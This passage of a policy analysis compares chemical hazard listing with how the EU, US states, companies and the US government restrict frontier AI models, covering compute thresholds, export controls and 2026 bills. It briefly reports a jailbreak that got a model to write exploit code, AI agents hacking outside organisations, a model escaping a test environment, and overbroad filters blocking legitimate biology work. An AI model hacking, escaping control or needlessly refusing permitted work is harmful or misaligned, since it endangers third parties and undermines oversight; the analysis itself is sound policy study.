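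Kristin Knox and colleagues at the same institute examined national blood and urine samples in 2024 and found that levels of many listed chemicals had fallen across the United States after California listed them. Californians generally had lower levels than other Americans. This is consistent with companies changing their products everywhere instead of making a special version for one state, but it does not prove that they did. California tends to list chemicals that are already under pressure from campaigners and other regulators, and a nationwide change leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

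Warning labels probably tell shoppers little. Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2016 that these labels use much the same words for serious and trivial dangers, so readers cannot tell which to take seriously. Businesses also have little reason to leave a label off, since an unnecessary one costs almost nothing and a missing one can lead to a lawsuit.

### For and against listing by hazard

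The clearest advantage of listing by hazard is speed. ECHA listed GenX about four months after the Netherlands submitted its dossier, whereas an EPA risk evaluation takes years. This comparison somewhat overstates ECHA's advantage, because a candidate listing imposes much lighter duties than an EPA rule and the dossier came late. Two of the main animal studies of GenX date from 2010, nine years before the listing. The "no data, no market" rule can produce evidence, but a government still has to act on it.

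A hazard list also removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant that the lobster ruling created. Under REACH, a substance can be listed even when information about exposure is lacking, and under Proposition 65 a business that wants an exemption has to measure exposure. In both systems a company can avoid the duties by finding a substitute, even before anyone has counted the people harmed.

The main drawback of listing by hazard is that it can cover too much. IARC places processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoke because its groups reflect how strong the evidence is, not how large the danger is. California's rules can have odd results for the same reason. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when the beans roast, although IARC had found no good evidence that coffee causes cancer. The state exempted coffee the following year.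 Exemptions and authorisations can correct such errors, but a small firm may find it cheaper to abandon a safe product than to apply for one.

Listing can also push companies towards a regrettable substitute, a replacement that turns out to be harmful too. A chemist replacing a listed substance looks for one that behaves like it, and the properties that make the substitute useful may also make it dangerous. PFOA is valued for its stability, and its replacement, GenX, turned out to break down just as slowly. Knox and colleagues found the same pattern with BPA, which is used in some plastics. After California listed it, levels in Americans fell by 15 per cent, while levels of the similar chemical BPS rose by 20 per cent. The Fifth Circuit faulted EPA's asbestos ban for neglecting this danger, but the EU's General Court treated alternatives as irrelevant to a candidate listing.

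One remedy is to list whole families of chemicals. In 2023 five European governments proposed restricting about 10,000 fluorinated substances together, so that companies could not replace a restricted substance with a similar one. ECHA's committees planned to finish assessing the proposal in 2026. Manufacturers object that the group includes solid plastics that pass through the body unchanged, and the governments answer that making and burning those plastics releases other members of the group. Nobody has tested most of the 10,000 separately, so a restriction broad enough to stop new substitutes like GenX will almost certainly cover some substances that would never have harmed anyone.

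## How frontier AI models are singled out for restriction today

The EU treats AI models much as it treats chemicals, applying stricter rules based on a model's properties before anyone has estimated how much harm it does. The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category aimed at frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Three American states have passed narrower laws, and the companies have written their own triggers for restrictions. In June 2026 the US government also used an export law to force two models offline.

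### The EU's presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises when developers build more advanced ones.

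Testing every model against that definition would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it predicts text well. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in under 12 days. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule that relies on compute can drift away from its purpose.

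A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, it may then argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the model stays in the category. Under Commission guidelines, the company should base its arguments on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Insufficient evidence therefore counts against the company, whereas under the Endangered Species Act it counts against the species.

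### Designating other models

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first five are the model's number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Commission has advised that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The last two criteria concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission also considers the number of individual users.

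The Act does not specify how much weight each criterion carries. Neither does the EU's test of "equivalent concern" for chemicals, and the court in the GenX case let the chemicals agency decide how to weigh the criteria. If EU judges give the Commission the same discretion, a designation will be hard to overturn when the Commission has discussed every criterion and explained its conclusion.

The Commission can start a designation itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who must give reasons for the alert. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A company can ask for reassessment six months after a designation, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. Alaska faced a similar rule when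 it tried to delist the ringed seal.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category. By early December 2026 it appeared not to have published one or announced any designations. It had put off work on the designation criteria in February, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Companies had been notifying it of their largest models since August 2025, so designation mattered only for models that the presumption did not cover.

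The more common complaint is that the presumption covers too many models. The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without new legislation, but it did not commit to doing so.

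### What the EU must show to restrict a model

A model in the category can still go on the market, but the company must test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

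The standard of proof for these powers is uneven. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The next clause, on restricting or recalling a model, is subject only to the article's opening words, "where necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect comparable evidence for the harsher measure, but the text does not require it.

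The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

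### Ten times more compute, and a gap

American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, but they have disagreed about what other criteria to add.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What else matters | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department could change the technical conditions | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
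| California's SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26 | Also covered models expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Legislators amended it |
| California's SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | Covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

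The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was the only one of these with a second route for covering models that achieve more with less compute. Without such a route, a compute threshold can miss frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If so, these models remain below the threshold even under California's rule, which also counts those stages. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

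SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone. A developer that has trained one must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but the reporting duty does not cover a later model below the compute threshold, however capable it is. This makes the EU's threshold look better. Raising it to 10^26 would answer the complaint that it covers too many models, but would also have excluded some of the strongest models of 2026.

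OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as another measure. It is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, and it falls as models improve. Companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based only on loss would therefore not cover some of the abilities that worry regulators.

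### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect then. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

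These duties apply on the basis of size and revenue, so the state does not have to prove that a model is dangerous. But the duties are mostly about disclosure. California and New York gave no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and Illinois appears to have done the same. New York came closest with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a version closer to California's, and the final law omitted the ban.

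SB 53 can still affect a release indirectly, because California may fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. Because the company chooses the thresholds in that framework, one that promises little faces little risk under the law, but it can't quietly ignore a promise it has made.

### Anthropic's "cannot rule out" decision

The most demanding triggers are in the companies' own frameworks. These set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company could not show that a new model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

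Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In one experiment, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is far easier than carrying one out, so the result was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. It was still enough to defeat a claim that the model was safe.

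The safeguards included filters that block help with such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

This rule is a precautionary presumption, which a private company, unlike the Fisheries Service, is free to adopt. It also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since ignorance now has consequences for the company. The rule's weakness is that models eventually pass every test that is easy to run. It then applies to every strong model and no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

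False alarms also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a very broad filter on biology, and over the following weeks it rewrote the rules to let more legitimate work through. Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that waiting until the filter was ready would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of acting early, provided that somebody later corrects the rule.

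### The higher threshold

In the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which now covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

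The "cannot rule out" approach is hardest to apply at the higher threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that threshold was less clear than it would like. Acting on doubt was fairly easy at the lower threshold, where it meant adding filters and security and releasing the model anyway. At the higher one, it could mean much more expensive security or a delayed release. That gives the company a motive to resolve its doubts by concluding that the model falls below the threshold, a motive the polar bear's listing did not create.

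Outsiders can check these judgments only in part. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different judgment in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, on whether models could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, but METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites. EPA lost the quail case for relying on unpublished files, but no court examines a company's risk report.

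The reports also lag behind the models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July and described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A trigger tied to public release would not apply to such a model while the company used it internally.

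A company can also rewrite its framework. Days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from its security standard. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards were not ready. It did so openly, arguing chiefly that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. Still, its framework had the same flaw as the Texas plan for the dunes sagebrush lizard, because those who made the promises could withdraw them.

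### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

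Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The company gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown for *Fortune* in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

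The letter gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

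Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It then ran its own tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The government published no evidence to the contrary.

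Anthropic is an interested party, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to repeat. It shows that what the Amazon researchers extracted was not dangerous in itself. It does not fully answer the government's underlying worry that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that only the safeguards separate the public from what Anthropic calls the best AI tool for attacking software. Nobody disputed the hazard, only the risk, which depended on whether the jailbreak could be widened. Neither side had shown much about that in public when the models went offline.

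### What the Commerce Department had to prove

The letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision specifies how likely the harm must be. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter also did not name the military intelligence uses it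 was meant to prevent.

It was also doubtful whether the law covered the case. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or pass to a foreigner inside it. Someone who types a question to Fable gets an answer but never receives the model. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

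Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. Another possible argument is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. Neither argument easily justifies barring a Canadian lawyer from asking Fable about a contract.

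The Commerce Department used a secret letter, although export law has a public list that assigns items classification numbers. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to that list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The department has often sent companies such letters about chip shipments to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department published no reasons for it, though even an emergency listing of a species requires published reasons, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

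### Lifting the controls

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted American partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The restriction had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although no law required the company to get approval for a release.

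In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what made them safe enough. He argues that a formal licensing agency, which he also opposes, would at least have to publish its reasons. The criticism is fair, because the public record shows what Anthropic changed but not what standard the change had to meet. OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request, so the uncertainty affected more than one company.

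No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would have had to decide what counts as an export without deferring to the department's reading. But the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including arbitrary-and-capricious review. Legion would therefore have had far more trouble arguing that the evidence against Fable was too weak than arguing that the law did not cover it.

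## What the US bills of 2026 would make the government prove

After lifting its June controls on Anthropic's models, the Trump administration kept holding back frontier models before release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, that the criteria for these decisions were "unspecified". The administration had a framework but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether a particular decision followed it.

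Several bills would write a standard into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an outright prohibition. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None of these is law, and any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

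| Proposal | Who must show what | How likely and how near the harm must be | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, in a written finding | A "foreseeable and material" risk that is "present or impending" | Administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, to get approval for a release | No emergency needed | Independent organisations assess the model |
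| SAFE AI Act, draft | The developer, to meet federal standards; the Secretary, to halt a model | "Serious and immediate danger" for an emergency halt | The sponsors promise due process |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The government, that a system has a banned trait | None | Courts, when the government enforces the ban |
| Anthropic's draft | The government, to a judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A judge decides before any block |
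| ARI's emergency power | A senior official, then the government in court | "Present or imminent severe harm" | A court reviews the order if it is to last beyond 72 hours |

### What "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that version. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and it would no longer override stronger state laws.

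The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

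The definition sets no minimum probability. "Material" presumably rules out a negligible chance, but a 2 per cent chance of a thousand deaths could well be material. The test is therefore closer to the "endanger" standard for leaded gasoline than to the "likely" standard in the Endangered Species Act.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this doesn't require the disaster itself to be close, so a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years' time already qualifies, and the word "imminent" adds very little. A developer would reply that an emergency power should apply only when disaster is close. The bill gives the literal reading some support, because the Secretary must normally offer the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, which implies that some imminent risks leave time for both. Since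 *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between these readings without deferring to the Secretary.

The Secretary must give the factual basis and main reasons for the finding. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must come with a technical assessment that uses them. The clause does not require the best available science, and a Secretary who has published no methods does not have to provide a technical assessment. A best-available-science rule would cover good tests devised by anyone, including tests whose results contradict the finding.

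According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. At an expedited hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

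The section would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department relied on a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models.

The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves a large gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below that threshold, so the Secretary could not have halted them, however capable they were. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise praises the bill, wants the regulator to be able to lower the threshold too, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated tests.

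### Benefits count in one test and not the other

The FRONTIER Act also has a routine test for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must consider the probability and size of both.

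This resembles Judge Wright's sliding scale for leaded gasoline, except that it also weighs benefits. If a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. A verifier who thought the model would save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research could approve it. Both figures would be guesses, and much of the evidence for the benefits would come from the company.

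The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could halt a model that a verifier had approved. But the verifier's duty to alert the Secretary within 72 hours applies only if the model both fails the benefits test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who thought the benefits outweighed an imminent risk would not have to refer the model, and the Secretary would have to learn of the risk in some other way, such as from the developer's own reports.

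Developers have reason to prefer lenient verifiers, though King argues that competition will keep verifiers honest because no developer wants one with a reputation for incompetence. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer. ARI would go further by having verifiers paid from a fund that the regulator runs and, once enough good verifiers exist, having the government choose one of each developer's two.

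### Going to a judge first, or within 72 hours

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would set a higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to block the release.

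Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is right if the draft would end the administration's informal holds on releases. But those holds rest on doubtful authority, and a company that challenged one might win. A court order under a clear statute would be harder to obtain than an informal hold but also harder to overturn. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, though the government would need its evidence ready.

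Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

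ARI's blueprint would let a named senior official halt development or recall a released model without first going to court. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

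Courts usually take substantial evidence to mean evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate, though the Fifth Circuit applied the standard strictly when it overturned the asbestos ban. What the government must prove matters more here, because evidence of imminent harm is much harder to find than evidence of a present risk, especially for a disaster that has never happened. Elsewhere ARI would allow the recall of a model that merely "risks causing" severe harm, so anyone turning the blueprint into a bill would have to choose between the two standards.

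ARI is far more cautious about ordinary supervision. If anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks the developer should halt until the dispute is resolved. This precautionary presumption makes the emergency power less important, since developers would have written most of the conditions for stopping into their own frameworks.

The blueprint also comes closest to a best-available-science clause. Federal standards would reflect best practices "as supported by leading safety science", and no revision could lower the public's margin of safety. But standards would have to rest on what models can do, not on "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". This would keep out speculation, but it might also keep out a well-founded forecast of what the next model will be able to do, which is the kind of evidence that put the polar bear on the endangered species list.

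### Restrictions that need no proof of danger

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard it as a formal version of what the administration already does. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require Energy Department testing before release.

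Under an approval rule, doubt keeps a model off the market, and the rule's effect depends heavily on how many qualified people the agency employs. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its commentary on OpenAI's legislative proposal, that a check before release works only in proportion to the capacity of the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is true if a model may go ahead when the agency misses its deadline. If the model has to wait, understaffing instead blocks models that nobody has found dangerous. Late decisions under a licensing law would therefore hurt the company, whereas under the Endangered Species Act they hurt the species.

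The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The draft would also let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI would not have to show that any particular model is dangerous to set such a limit, but it would need an agreed way to measure capability, which the companies have not settled on. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have to judge emergencies without federal standards.

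Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would not have to prove anything for the waiting period to apply. Similarly, US chemicals law requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Amodei's plan goes well beyond the draft his company had circulated weeks earlier, under which the government could block a model only by persuading a judge.

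The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. Congress would have decided in advance that these traits are too dangerous, so the government would only have to show that a system has one. This is listing by hazard, and if the list is too broad, it has the same weakness as California's chemical warnings. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the list is too broad. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

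Another bipartisan bill also relies on hazard. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could shut down systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The word "capable" suggests that good safeguards might not prevent a shutdown, since a model can still have a dangerous ability that its filters block.

### How sure the government should be

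All the emergency powers assume that somebody can recognise a catastrophe in advance, as the trade publication Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out. Tests can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. Suppose that one frontier model in 100 poses a catastrophic danger, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so a flagged model would have about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous.

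If the law required danger to be more likely than not, an official could never act on that test alone. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If failing to stop a dangerous model does 100 times as much damage as halting a safe one, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 per cent. People who favour a demanding standard doubt that ratio, and they point out that at a 1 per cent chance, 99 of every 100 halts would be needless. The June order cut off every user of two models because of a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match.

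A second, independent test that is as accurate as the first would flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 10 of the 99 safe ones, raising the chance that a model flagged twice is dangerous to 45 per cent. This is a good argument for letting officials impose a short halt on modest evidence and requiring more evidence for a longer one, as both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would. The argument is weaker if the second test shares the flaws of the first.

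Critics also fear that officials would use a vague power to favour some companies over others. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Expensive testing rules favour large companies, which can afford them, but a high standard of proof can also help those companies by making it harder for the government to stop them. The danger of capture is a reason for published criteria and outside review, but it does not by itself show how much evidence the government should need.

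The case for a lenient standard of proof is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so an order issued after the release achieves little. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a substantial modification that requires a new risk assessment, but it does not lower the standard of proof for halting a release. When a model runs only on the company's own computers, the government can wait for better evidence, unless the concern is that the model will escape.

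The developers also hold most of the evidence. ARI (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that outsiders, including lawmakers, lack "meaningful insight into what these models can do". If the government bears the burden of proof and cannot inspect the company, a company that tests less is safer from regulation, as the lobster industry was when nobody could estimate the harm. Requiring companies to test their models and give the government access largely solves this problem without moving the burden of proof.

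### Where the lawsuits would come

Developers could argue that blocking a model restricts speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film lacks protection, and may hold it back only briefly in the meantime. ARI's 72-hour rule and Anthropic's draft would be consistent with that ruling. A system like MONITOR's, in which the developer has to win approval, would be consistent with it only if the law added similar safeguards.

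It is unclear whether *Freedman* applies to AI models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A restriction on a model helping people make weapons would be easier to defend than one on its opinions.

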